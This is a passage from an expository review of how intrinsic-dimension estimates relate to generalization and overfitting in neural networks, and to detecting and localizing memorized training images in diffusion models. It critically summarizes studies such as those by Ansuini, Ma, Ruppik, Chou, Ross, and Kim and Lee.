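In the best-known comparison, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) ran TwoNN on the layers of 14 classifiers already trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories, estimated the dimension of each category separately and averaged the results. The estimates rose in the early layers and fell towards the output. In the VGG networks and ResNets, they peaked between about 100 and 120, roughly 20% to 40% of the way through the network.

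The height of the peak is unreliable because 500 points are far too few to estimate such high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer also proved that the true dimension cannot rise between layers of this kind. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the estimates rise because early layers remove irrelevant variation in brightness and contrast. They tested this on a small MNIST classifier whose estimates had shown no early rise. They added a random brightness shift to each image, the same for all of its pixels. This stretched the data along one direction and lowered the estimated dimension of the images from about 13 to about 3. The retrained network still classified about 98% of digits correctly, and its estimates now rose before they fell. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a similar explanation for the early rise.

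Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower dimension tended to have lower top-5 error, which is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The correlation between dimension and this error was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

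Linear measures did not show the same patterns. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, about 200 principal components were needed to cover 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. The number of components also varied across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, whereas the TwoNN estimate was flat across layers before training. Random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the last hidden layer had a far higher estimated dimension, which kept growing with the sample size. At least in this layer, the TwoNN estimate reflects more than how widely the variance is spread.

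Ansuini and colleagues also trained the MNIST classifier on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. It fitted every training label, but the dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of falling. In the output layer, the dimension almost reached 10, the maximum for a layer with 10 units.

In an appendix experiment, Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 50 different random initializations and found no correlation between last-layer dimension and accuracy (r = −0.003). They think the runs differed too little in accuracy for a correlation to appear. The main correlation of 0.94 thus mostly reflects differences between architectures, which also vary in depth and in the size of the last hidden layer (512 to 4,096 units). It is little help in choosing between two similar versions of the same model.

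### The dimension of the training data

How well a network generalizes also depends on the dimension of its training data. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, start from the distance between a new image and its nearest training image. With $N$ training images on a $d$-dimensional surface, this distance is typically proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If the true labels and the network's outputs change only gradually with distance, a nearby training image limits the error on the new one. For large $N$, this gives a bound on the test loss $L$ of roughly

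$$L \lesssim C\,K\,N^{-1/d}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $K$ is the "label sharpness". For two classes, $K$ is estimated as one divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels. Increasing the training set from 500 to 1,750 images lowers the bound by 12% in 10 dimensions, but by only 4% in 30.

Konz and Mazurowski trained six networks on two-class tasks from four ordinary image datasets and seven radiology datasets, with 500 to 1,750 training images. Within each group of datasets, test loss generally rose with the dimension of the data, estimated by the MLE with 20 neighbours. The loss was higher and rose more steeply for the radiology images. They attribute this to sharper radiology labels (about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for ordinary images), as a small tumour can change the label of an otherwise similar scan.

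Label sharpness explains only part of this difference. In the formula, a higher $K$ multiplies the loss by the same factor at every dimension. On the logarithmic scale that Konz and Mazurowski plot, this raises the curve without making it steeper. They acknowledge that other factors may contribute.

They also derive a similar law for the dimension of a network's representations, and find that the dimension of the data is an approximate upper limit on that of the representations. The data's dimension can indicate roughly how many examples a task needs, but not whether a particular network has overfitted, because it is the same for every network trained on those data.

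### Regularization

Regularization is any change to training that discourages overly complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and dropout switches off random units during training. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of each. Every network classified its training images perfectly, so training accuracy could not distinguish them.

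Stronger regularization lowered the TwoNN dimension of validation images in the last layer. As regularization increased, validation accuracy first rose and then fell, while the last-layer dimension kept falling. The peak dimension, found after the first block of layers, dropped rapidly at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues suggest that the early layers were no longer extracting enough varied features.

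They therefore divided the peak dimension by the last-layer dimension, and found that networks with a higher ratio tended to have higher validation accuracy. Suppose one network goes from a peak of 60 to a final value of 10, and an over-regularized one goes from 24 to 8. The second has the lower last-layer dimension, but its ratio is only 3, compared with 6 for the first.

These experiments establish that regularization changes dimension; a comparison of already trained networks cannot show this. They leave open whether lower dimension causes better generalization, because regularization could affect dimension and generalization separately.

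### Fitting wrong labels

A network can fit wrong labels only by memorizing them, so training on them lets researchers observe memorization within a single run. Ma and colleagues estimated LID in the layer just before the output. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they averaged the MLE over 10 batches of 128 images, with 20 neighbours per image. The average fell and then rose when 40% of labels were wrong, whereas it fell and then levelled off with correct labels.

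Their training method uses the rise as a trigger. It declares a turning point when an epoch's average LID is more than two standard deviations above the mean of a preceding window of epochs. It then restores the network from the previous epoch and begins replacing each given label $y$ with a mixture of that label and the network's own prediction $\hat y$:

$$y^* = \alpha y + (1-\alpha)\hat y, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(-\frac{i}{T}\cdot\frac{\text{LID}_i}{\min_{j<i}\text{LID}_j}\right)$$

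Here $i$ is the current epoch and $T$ is the total number of epochs. Halfway through training, $\alpha$ is 0.61 if LID equals its earlier minimum and 0.55 if it is 20% higher. Most of the shift towards the network's own predictions therefore comes from the increase in $i$, and LID mainly determines when the shift starts.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with 60% of labels wrong, the method reached a test accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary training and 62.6% for the best of four other correction methods. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, the method reached 83.4%, ordinary training 73.5%, and the best other correction method 82.8%. With correct labels on CIFAR-10, the method made almost no difference (89.4% against 89.3%). The comparison did not include the same schedule with a starting time chosen without LID, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes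 from measuring dimension.

A rise in dimension does not always mean overfitting. When Ansuini and colleagues tracked a VGG-16 during training on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the last-layer dimension dropped and then slowly rose, with negligible overfitting. They concluded that how well dimension indicates overfitting may depend on the architecture and dataset.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, appear to report that dimension falls as a network memorizes wrong labels, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found. They treated the representations of all images with the same label as one cloud. Rather than use a neighbour estimator, they computed the cloud's dimension from the points that matter most for separating it from other clouds with a flat boundary. They did this at every layer, with 50 images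 for each of 100 classes. Their main example is a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 with some labels randomly reassigned.

Stephenson and colleagues grouped the mislabelled images by their wrong labels and, separately, by their true classes. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the images formed well-separated clouds by true class in the later layers, although the network had never seen their true labels. They were barely separable when grouped by wrong label. By the end of training this had reversed. The wrong-label clouds had become smaller and lower-dimensional in the later layers, and the true-class clouds had become tangled again. The early layers hardly changed.

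The two results are compatible because they describe different sets of points. Suppose pictures of trucks, ships and horses are all mislabelled "cat". They start out scattered, so the set has a high dimension, which falls as the network gathers them together to fit the label. A neighbour estimator compares each of these pictures with whatever lies nearby, including real cats. If a truck remains an outlier among the cats, as Ma and colleagues argue, its LID rises even as the dimension of the mislabelled set falls.

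If memorization happens mostly in late layers, undoing changes there should reverse it. Stephenson and colleagues reset only the last convolutional layer of the fully trained VGG-16 to its weights from an earlier epoch. The resulting network was more than 90% as accurate as the best network obtained by early stopping (ending training when test accuracy peaks). This supports monitoring the late layers for memorization, although the experiment did not change dimension directly, only weights.

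They also varied the width of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels. As the network got wider, test accuracy got worse and then better, a pattern known as double descent, while the dimension of the test-image clouds fell, rose and fell again. A wider network can therefore have a higher or lower dimension than a narrower one, depending on which widths are compared.

### Delayed generalization

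Small transformers trained on arithmetic sometimes memorize all their training examples and learn the general rule only much later. Researchers call this grokking. In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 197, which means keeping the remainder after dividing by 197. For example, 155 + 88 is 243, so the answer is 46. There are 38,809 possible addition problems, and different runs trained on 10% to 50% of them.

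All the runs quickly reached almost perfect training accuracy. The mean LID of the training tokens in the last layer rose over the first few thousand steps, then dropped significantly in the runs that learned to solve unseen sums. It stayed mostly flat in the runs with 10% and 15% of the data, which did not generalize within 60,000 steps.

The drop in dimension came at about the same time as the improvement on unseen sums, both in individual runs and on average. It therefore indicated that generalization was under way but did not predict it. The signal is still useful because it can be measured from training examples alone, and accuracy on those examples did not indicate which runs would succeed.

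Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had found a similar drop in 16 small transformers trained on modular division. The lowest last-layer dimension averaged 8.53 in models that generalized and 16.16 in those that did not within 40,000 steps. When training data were scarce and generalization came late, the dimension spiked just as the models began to generalize, then fell below its earlier plateau, so treating every rise as a sign of overfitting would have been wrong for these models.

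These tasks have an exact rule that a network either finds or doesn't. Most language tasks have no such rule, so larger models may not show a comparably sharp drop.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task or body of text. Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model that fills in hidden words, on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues between people. They compared the last-layer LID of tokens before and after fine-tuning, using dialogues left out of the fine-tuning data.

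Fine-tuning on MultiWOZ clearly lowered LID on MultiWOZ text but hardly changed it on unrelated text. The standardized difference (the change in the mean divided by the typical spread between tokens) was 1.19 for MultiWOZ, 0.08 for Reddit comments and 0.10 for Wikipedia. If the estimates followed normal distributions of equal spread, a random MultiWOZ token from the original model would have a higher LID than one from the fine-tuned model about 80% of the time. For Reddit and Wikipedia tokens, this would happen 52% to 53% of the time.

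The drop was about the same on MultiWOZ's training, validation and test dialogues, so it can show what kind of text the model was fine-tuned on, but not which passages were in the training set, let alone which ones the model memorized. Fine-tuning can also change LID on unrelated text. When Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-medium on Wikipedia, LID fell on Wikipedia but rose on Reddit comments and dialogues.

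The next experiment trained a model to track what a user has asked for during a dialogue. Its validation loss was lowest after 7,500 batches, where training would normally stop. But the share of turns in which it tracked every request correctly kept improving until roughly 25,000 batches. Mean LID was still falling at 7,500 batches and levelled off at about 25,000, so it was a better guide to when to stop than validation loss.

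In a BERT classifier trained on seven emotion classes, mean LID dropped from 9.94 to 7.25 after one epoch, then climbed to about 8 by the end of training. Validation loss rose strongly over the same period, which is consistent with overfitting. In the dialogue model, however, LID kept falling after validation loss passed its minimum, so a falling LID does not guarantee a falling validation loss.

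The first epoch was also not clearly the best place to stop on the emotion task. Ruppik and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score that combines how many true cases a classifier finds with how many of its detections are correct. The average that counted all emotions equally kept improving for about three epochs, while the average weighted by how common each emotion is began to decline after the second. Stopping at the minimum LID would have meant worse performance on rare emotions.

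Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of RoBERTa's vectors raised the dimension estimates by more than 1, compared with a rise of about 0.75 in the emotion classifier. The comparison is rough because the two models differ, but it is a reason to process every checkpoint with the same numerical precision and settings. Ruppik and colleagues recommend looking at changes from the starting value, because the estimates are not comparable between architectures.

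### Predicting failure on new classes

Low dimension can be a disadvantage when a network has to handle classes it was not trained on. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs can ignore the differences between a Siamese and a tabby, but anyone who later uses its representations to recognize cat breeds needs those differences.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested whether the geometry of the original classes predicts this kind of failure. Like Stephenson and colleagues, they measured class clouds rather than neighbour distances. Their formula for the difficulty of separating $P$ clouds is

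$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

$N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of random directions that usually preserve enough information to separate the clouds with a flat boundary. $D$ is the effective dimension of the clouds, and $R$ is their radius relative to the distance between them. The utility $\Psi$ is low when the network has compressed the clouds without making them easier to separate. For two clouds with $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, reducing $D$ from 10 to 8 lowers $N_{\text{crit}}$ from 11.1 to 8.9. Other things being equal, compression therefore makes the original classes easier to separate.

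Chou and colleagues trained several network designs on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and weight decay. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its representations of CIFAR-100 images. Networks with a higher effective dimension on CIFAR-10 did better on CIFAR-100. In a conference poster, they report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 for five designs.

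Chou and colleagues then applied the result to 20 ImageNet architectures that the PyTorch library offers with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that whichever set had the higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better to nine other image datasets. One of the RegNet models fits this prediction well. Its v1 weights have a dimension of 11.35, compared with 9.19 for v2. Despite its lower ImageNet accuracy, v1 was better at recognizing aircraft types, at 40.4% against 23.0%.

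Overall, 92 of 126 predictions (73.02%) were correct. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy identified the better set in 37.22% of cases, but that figure covers all 20 architectures, including those for which geometry gave no clear prediction. It would have been correct in 40 of the same 126 comparisons. The poster includes one more architecture, with five of nine predictions correct, which lowers the success rate to 72%.

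Always choosing v1, without measuring anything, would have done nearly as well, getting 85 of the 126 comparisons right. The seven additional successes from using geometry all come from WideResNet, the only architecture tested for which geometry favoured v2. The comparisons are probably not independent, since each pair of weights is used in nine of them and some v2 weights may come from similar training recipes. The test supports the link between compression and poor transfer, but it does not yet show that dimension is much better than a good guess about training recipes.

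The link also depends on the type of change to the data. For noisy or pixelated versions of CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Untrained networks have very high dimension yet generalize poorly, so the rule makes sense only for trained networks with similar accuracy.

### The dimension of the training path

Some researchers measure the weights instead of the representations. Each training step changes the weights slightly, and the successive weight vectors trace a path through a space with one axis per weight. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that networks whose paths have a lower dimension should have a smaller generalization gap. Under their assumptions, for a large enough number of training examples $n$, the gap everywhere on the path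 is at most

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim + 1)\,\log^2(nL^2)}{n} + \frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. $B$ is the largest possible loss, $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the weights, and $M$ measures how strongly the path depends on the particular training sample. With 50,000 examples, $B = L = M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound is 0.24 for a path of dimension 5 and 0.44 for dimension 20.

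Birdal and colleagues estimated the dimension by applying the spanning-tree method to the recorded weight vectors. The estimate correlated strongly with the generalization gap for several optimizers, the procedures that update the weights. Penalizing high path dimension also improved test accuracy, mostly for training settings that otherwise performed poorly.

The bound applies to an idealized continuous path, but the estimate is computed from finitely many recorded points, so a correlation between the estimate and the generalization gap does not confirm the theorem.

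Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* that differences in training settings confound the correlation between path dimension and generalization. For example, a higher learning rate could change both, making them correlate even if neither affected the other. The path dimension also failed to predict generalization for networks with poor starting weights, and it showed double descent as model size varied.

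### Correlation, tracking and prediction

A correlation across models can help in choosing an architecture, but it does not justify stopping a run when its dimension rises. That requires evidence from within single runs, and preferably a rule fixed in advance that beats a simple alternative. The studies differ considerably in which of these they provide:

| Link | Type of evidence | Main reason for caution |
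|---|---|---|
| Lower last-layer dimension, fewer errors (Ansuini and colleagues) | Correlation across 14 networks | No correlation across 50 retrainings of one network |
| Higher data dimension, higher test loss (Konz and Mazurowski) | Correlation across datasets | Same value for every network trained on the data |
| Stronger regularization, lower last-layer dimension (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues) | Controlled changes to one network design | Accuracy falls when regularization is too strong |
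| LID rises while a network fits wrong labels (Ma and colleagues) | Tracking within runs, and a rule that changed training | No comparison with the same schedule without LID |
| LID drops when a model generalizes late (*Less is More*) | Tracking within runs | Simultaneous with the improvement, and only on small arithmetic tasks |
| Lower class-cloud dimension, worse transfer to new classes (Chou and colleagues) | Correlation across training settings, then predictions for other networks | Always choosing v1 does nearly as well |
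| Lower path dimension, smaller generalization gap (Birdal and colleagues) | Correlation across training settings, and a penalty that changed training | Training settings may explain the correlation |

For someone training a single model, the most defensible use of intrinsic dimension is to track the late-layer dimension of a fixed set of inputs and test the model on labelled data after a sustained change. A rise can come from overfitting, harmless late training or the start of generalization, and the dimension estimate alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

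## Detecting memorized images and text

A network's average dimension may suggest that it is memorizing something, but not which items, so checking whether an image generator has copied a particular photograph requires a score for that photograph. Ross and colleagues propose the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of the model manifold, the surface on which the generator's samples lie. In their experiments, copies tend to have low LID, although another score separates copies better when the image's caption is available. The evidence for text is weaker, because the main study measures each passage with a different model from the one that memorizes it.

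### The manifold memorization hypothesis

Each image $x$ has two relevant dimensions. $\text{LID}_*(x)$ is the number of independent ways in which real images like $x$ vary, and $\text{LID}_\theta(x)$ is the number of ways in which the model can vary its output around $x$. The manifold memorization hypothesis holds that a model memorizes at $x$ when its manifold passes through $x$ but has too few dimensions there. Ross and colleagues distinguish two cases:

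- In overfitting-driven memorization, $\text{LID}_\theta(x) < \text{LID}_*(x)$. The model has lost variation that real images have.
- In data-driven memorization, $\text{LID}_\theta(x)$ is low but matches $\text{LID}_*(x)$. The model describes the data correctly, and the data hardly vary.

Suppose photographs of living rooms vary in 200 ways, but a generator keeps drawing one room from its training set and changes only the colour of the sofa. A colour takes three numbers, so the model's local intrinsic dimension (LID) is about 3 there, far below the data's 200, because the model has overfitted. A company's logo looks the same everywhere, so even an accurate model has an LID near 0 at the logo, though the company may still object to the copies.

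More data or a model that generalizes better can fix the overfitting but won't stop the model from reproducing the logo. Developers can address that by removing the logo from the training data. Steering generation towards outputs with higher LID could in principle reduce both kinds of memorization. The usual test for overfitting, which compares the likelihoods the model assigns to training images and new ones, can't reveal data-driven memorization.

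Under an older definition, a model copies a training point $x$ if it gives the area around $x$ far more probability than the true distribution does. Overfitting-driven memorization meets this definition. If the true data form a sheet and the model has collapsed to a line through $x$, the true probability within a small distance $r$ of $x$ is proportional to $r^2$, while the model's is proportional to $r$. The ratio of the model's probability to the true probability grows like $1/r$, so it exceeds any threshold once $r$ is small enough. A perfect model of the logo gives it exactly the true probability, so its logos don't count as copies under the older definition.

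The hypothesis assumes that the model manifold roughly follows the real data. In a badly fitted model, a low LID has no clear connection with copying.

### Duplicates and specific captions

Duplicated training images are a well-known cause of copying. A continuous distribution practically never yields the same point twice, so exact duplicates in a random sample mean that the distribution puts positive probability on a single point. Ross and colleagues prove that this happens exactly where $\text{LID}_*$ is 0. If one stock photograph made up 0.1% of all images, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten copies of it, and a perfect model would produce it about once per thousand outputs. Near-duplicates, such as one poster printed with different dates, give a low but positive LID.

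This classifies duplication as data-driven, which is debatable because the label depends on which distribution counts as the true one. A poster that appears a thousand times in a web crawl is a real feature of the crawl. But if the model is supposed to learn what posters look like, the repetition is a sampling error, and a model that copies the poster has overfitted.

Specific captions lower the dimension too. A caption $c$ adds constraints and can't remove any, so

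$$\text{LID}_*(x \mid c) \le \text{LID}_*(x)$$

The caption "The Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai" allows almost no variation in the image, unlike "a wave", which allows a great deal. A very specific caption can also cause overfitting if few training images match it.

### Tests on a circle and on CIFAR-10

Ross and colleagues first trained a diffusion model on 100 points, some from a circle and the rest all at its centre. By chance, one point on the circle lay far from the others. The model produced near-exact copies of this point, where the true LID is 1, and also copied the centre, where it is 0. FLIPD, which estimates LID from the score of a diffusion model, gave about 0 at both, so only the true LID distinguished the two kinds of memorization.

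They next drew 50,000 images from each of two generators trained on CIFAR-10: iDDPM, a diffusion model, and StyleGAN2-ADA, which maps random codes to images in a single step. For each image they found the closest training image by two measures, one using a network built to recognize copied pictures and the other using pixel distance, adjusted for how crowded that part of the dataset is. They inspected the closest matches by eye and labelled each one as an exact copy, a partial copy or not memorized. They left images without a close match unlabelled, assuming that few were copies.

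LID was generally lower for copies than for other images in both generators. Ross and colleagues estimated it with the normal bundle method for iDDPM and from the singular values of the Jacobian for StyleGAN2-ADA. To separate the two kinds of memorization, they also used local principal components to estimate the dimension of the real data around the matching training images. This dimension was much lower for exact copies, which suggests data-driven memorization. For partial copies, it was similar to that of images the model had not memorized, but the model's own LID was lower, which suggests overfitting.

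The separation may be somewhat overstated for iDDPM, because the researchers chose the noise level for the normal bundle method by checking how well its estimates tracked memorization in 1,000 generated images. Anyone without labelled copies would have to choose the noise level another way.

### Simple images also score low

The LID estimates of memorized and other images overlapped, mainly because a simple image has few ways to vary, whether or not the model has memorized it. The StyleGAN2-ADA samples with the lowest LID were the simplest, not necessarily the memorized ones. Simple images are also more likely to be memorized, so a detector that measured only simplicity could appear to detect memorization.

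As a partial remedy, Ross and colleagues divided each LID estimate by the size in bytes of the image's PNG file. PNG is a lossless format that stores plain pictures in fewer bytes. Suppose a plain sky has an LID of 60 and takes 600 bytes, while a copied picture of a car has an LID of 100 and takes 2,500. The sky looks more suspicious at first because its LID is lower, but after the division the car has the lower value, 0.04 compared with 0.1. In the real data, copied cars moved to the bottom of the ranking, but the overall separation improved only slightly.

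Osada controlled for simplicity more directly, using another diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. He compared memorized images with others chosen to have a similar range of PNG lengths, and estimated LID with LHSD, the method that counts flat directions around a point. LID separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.9987, which is good evidence that it captures something about copying beyond file size. A detector might not do as well on a generator's ordinary output, which includes plain images that the matched comparison leaves out.

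### Stable Diffusion and the guidance vector

Stable Diffusion produces larger images from written captions. Ross and colleagues tested version 1.5 on 86 training images that Webster had identified as exact copies. For comparison, they used 2,000 images from LAION (the web collection that supplied the training data), 2,000 photographs from the COCO dataset and all 251 cartoon monsters from the Tuxemon dataset. FLIPD was the only estimator fast enough for models of this size.

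The model can process an image with its caption or with an empty one, so FLIPD gives a conditional and an unconditional LID. The researchers compared both with a third score, the length of the guidance vector. When it generates an image, the model computes one score function with the caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$s_{\text{guided}} = s(x,\varnothing) + \lambda\,\bigl(s(x,c) - s(x,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

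The bracket is the guidance vector, and $\lambda$, often 7.5, sets how strongly the caption steers the image. Wen and colleagues had found that this vector is unusually long when a caption leads to a copy. Ross and colleagues connect its length to dimension. Near a surface, the score has a large component along every direction that leads off it, so the score is longer when the surface has fewer dimensions.

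All three scores separated the 86 memorized images from most of the others. The guidance vector separated them most clearly, but it requires the caption. Unconditional LID needs only the image and the model, so it can be used even when the training caption is unknown. Simplicity doesn't explain the result here, because the Tuxemon monsters had smaller PNG files than the memorized images but consistently higher LID. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of memorization apart, because they knew of no way to estimate the true dimension for images of this size.

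Large scores don't prove copying, because an accurate model also needs them to stay on any low-dimensional surface. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) argues that memorization always comes with exploding scores, so their absence indicates that the model has not memorized.

Ross and colleagues also used these scores to prevent copying. They calculated which words in a caption contributed most to a low FLIPD estimate or a long guidance vector, and had GPT-4 replace them with similar words. The new images resembled the training image less, and still matched the original caption better than images generated after GPT-4 replaced randomly chosen words. FLIPD and the guidance vector worked about equally well. Adjusting the caption's internal representation to maximize FLIPD worked badly, because it filled the images with chaotic, meaningless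 textures that raised the dimension.

### Dimensions disappear gradually

A model can shift gradually from full variety to exact copies. *Losing dimensions* examined diffusion models trained on subsets of five image datasets, ranging from two images to the complete set. It estimated the dimension of each model's manifold around the origin. The estimate was stable for training sets of about 10,000 images or more, fell smoothly between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero below that.

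In a small artificial example, memorization removed the dimensions with the most variance first. The data had 30 coordinates but varied in only seven directions, two with a variance of 1 and five with a variance of 0.3. With plenty of data, the network's estimated dimension was seven. With fewer points, it was seven at moderate noise but five at lower noise, because the network had memorized the positions along the two directions with the most variance. With even fewer points, the estimate never reached seven.

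A network memorizes the most prominent variation first, roughly because a given number of points lie further apart along a wide direction than along a narrow one. As the noise shrinks, it becomes smaller than the wide gaps first, and the network then treats the points on either side as isolated. In images, the overall composition could therefore become fixed while smaller details still vary, which would look much like a partial copy.

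This experiment doesn't establish that the dimension falls before copying begins, which would make it a more useful signal. The CIFAR-10 models went from mostly copying to mostly generating new images as the training set grew from about 2,000 to 16,000 images, and the dimension changed over much the same range. The estimates also describe one fixed point, not particular memorized images.

### Learning the surface before copying

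Training time matters as well as the amount of data. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, show that a diffusion model can learn the surface on which the data lie before it learns the score accurately enough to memorize. On a $k$-dimensional surface, $N$ training points leave gaps of about $N^{-1/k}$. A model with only a roughly accurate score at low noise can cover the surface down to a scale of about

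$$N^{-\beta/(4k)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the surface is. For $\beta$ above 4 this is finer than the gaps, so the model generates new points between the training points. With a million points in ten dimensions and $\beta = 8$, the two scales are 0.25 and 0.06, ignoring constants.

The theorem assumes a smooth, closed surface, data that leave no part of the surface nearly empty, and an accurate score at high noise. Real images probably meet these conditions only partly. But Shen and colleagues saw the same order in their training runs. The distance between generated samples and the true surface fell quickly, while the share of memorized samples stayed low until later.

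A larger training set can delay copying. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that the number of training steps before text diffusion models began to copy grew in proportion to the size of the training set. The losses on training and validation text fell together until that point, then diverged.

If a model starts copying training images only late in training, an earlier version of the same model can serve as a baseline. An image with low local intrinsic dimension (LID) in both versions is probably simple, while a drop in LID from the earlier version to the later one suggests overfitting.

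### Locating the copied part of an image

LID gives one number for a whole image, so it can't show which part is a copy. Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* that two images with the same LID can differ completely in which parts are copied. If a 64 by 64 pixel image has an LID of 64, those 64 dimensions could allow an object's shape and lighting to change throughout the image. They could also all lie within one 8 by 8 patch, with the other 4,032 pixels fixed to match a training image.

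Their method measures the curvature of the log-density at each coordinate $i$,

$$h_i(x) = -\frac{\partial^2 \log p_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

which is large where the model allows little variation. Take four pixels that vary in two directions, with noise of 0.1. If both directions involve all four pixels equally, each pixel has a curvature of about 50. If two pixels vary freely and two are fixed, the curvatures are about 1, 1, 100 and 100. The total is about 200 either way and reflects the number of dimensions, while the individual values show where the variation is missing.

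Raw curvature has the same weakness as LID, because a plain black background also varies little. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature of a model that fits the training images less closely. That model can be the original one run without the caption, or a less-trained version of it.

Suppose adding a caption lowers the LID of a detailed photograph from 1,000 to 100 and that of a plain drawing from 140 to 100. Stable Diffusion represents an image with about 16,000 numbers, so the total curvature with the caption is about $15{,}900/\sigma^2$ for both images. Subtracting the curvature without the caption leaves $900/\sigma^2$ for the photograph and $40/\sigma^2$ for the drawing.

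The subtraction also helps to explain why the guidance vector works. For a given image, averaged over the captions that could accompany it,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\bigl(s_i(x,c)-s_i(x,\varnothing)\bigr)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_c\left[h_i(x,c)-h_i(x,\varnothing)\right]$$

The left side is the squared guidance vector at one coordinate, so the vector's squared length approximates the total difference in curvature. This difference is roughly the number of dimensions that the caption removes. The equation is only approximate for a single caption, but it becomes more accurate towards the end of generation.

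Kim and Lee tested the maps against Webster's masks, which mark the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training images. They scored each method by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two cover. For partial copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, raw curvature scored 0.586, hardly better than marking the entire image (0.560). An earlier method based on the model's attention maps scored 0.751, and the curvature differences scored 0.899 and 0.921. These are best-case figures because Kim and Lee chose the threshold that gave each method its highest score.

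The advantage nearly disappeared with version 2.1, where the two curvature differences scored 0.943 and 0.947 and the attention method scored 0.933. When the test included images that the model had not memorized, the attention method did better, scoring 0.956 against 0.866 for the higher-scoring curvature difference. About 85% of the memorized captions for this version begin with "Shaw Floors", and many produce pictures with plain floors, which suit the attention method.

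Averaging each map over the image gives a single detection score. The table shows each score's AUROC and the share of memorized captions it detected at a 1% false positive rate. The tests used 500 memorized captions for version 1.4 and 219 for version 2.1.

| Average score | AUROC, v1.4 | Caught, v1.4 | AUROC, v2.1 | Caught, v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw curvature | 0.861 | 8.2% | 0.775 | 0% |
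| Attention map | 0.886 | 39.0% | 0.945 | 87.7% |
| Curvature difference, no caption | 0.997 | 98.2% | 0.995 | 95.0% |
| Curvature difference, less-trained model | 0.989 | 90.0% | 0.996 | 96.3% |
| Score difference, no caption | 0.997 | 98.2% | 0.997 | 96.8% |
| Score difference, less-trained model | 0.998 | 98.8% | 0.993 | 96.8% |

The first row is the closest to a test of LID on its own, since average raw curvature is proportional to one of the terms in FLIPD. Raw curvature had an AUROC of 0.861 but caught only one memorized caption in twelve at a 1% false positive rate. Subtracting a baseline improved detection substantially. Even so, a 1% false positive rate is too high if copies are rare, since it means about 100 false alarms per 10,000 outputs.

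Comparing curvature with a baseline can also miss memorized images. If a model reproduces an image even without its caption, the unconditional curvature is already high, so the difference may be small. The difference may also be small if the baseline is a less-trained version of the model that has already memorized the image. Detection still worked for version 2.1, although its baseline, version 2.0, also copies training images. Kim and Lee infer that curvature keeps growing with further training after memorization begins.

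They also argue that data-driven memorization isn't a fault, because a black background that the caption asks for isn't a copy of anything. They treat copies that result from duplicates as overfitting instead. This distinction makes sense for diagnosing a model, but a company worried about trademarks needs to know about any reproduction, whatever its cause. The method also doesn't cover memorized concepts, such as a celebrity's face or an artist's style, where the variation extends over the whole image.

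### Text measured through another model

The best-known study of text is by Arnold, who took 1,000 sequences of 150 tokens from the Pile, the training data of the GPT-Neo language models. The sequences fell into three groups by how often they appeared in that data: fewer than 10 times, 10 to 99 times and 100 to 999 times. Arnold tested whether four models, with about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6.0 billion parameters, continued each sequence word for word.

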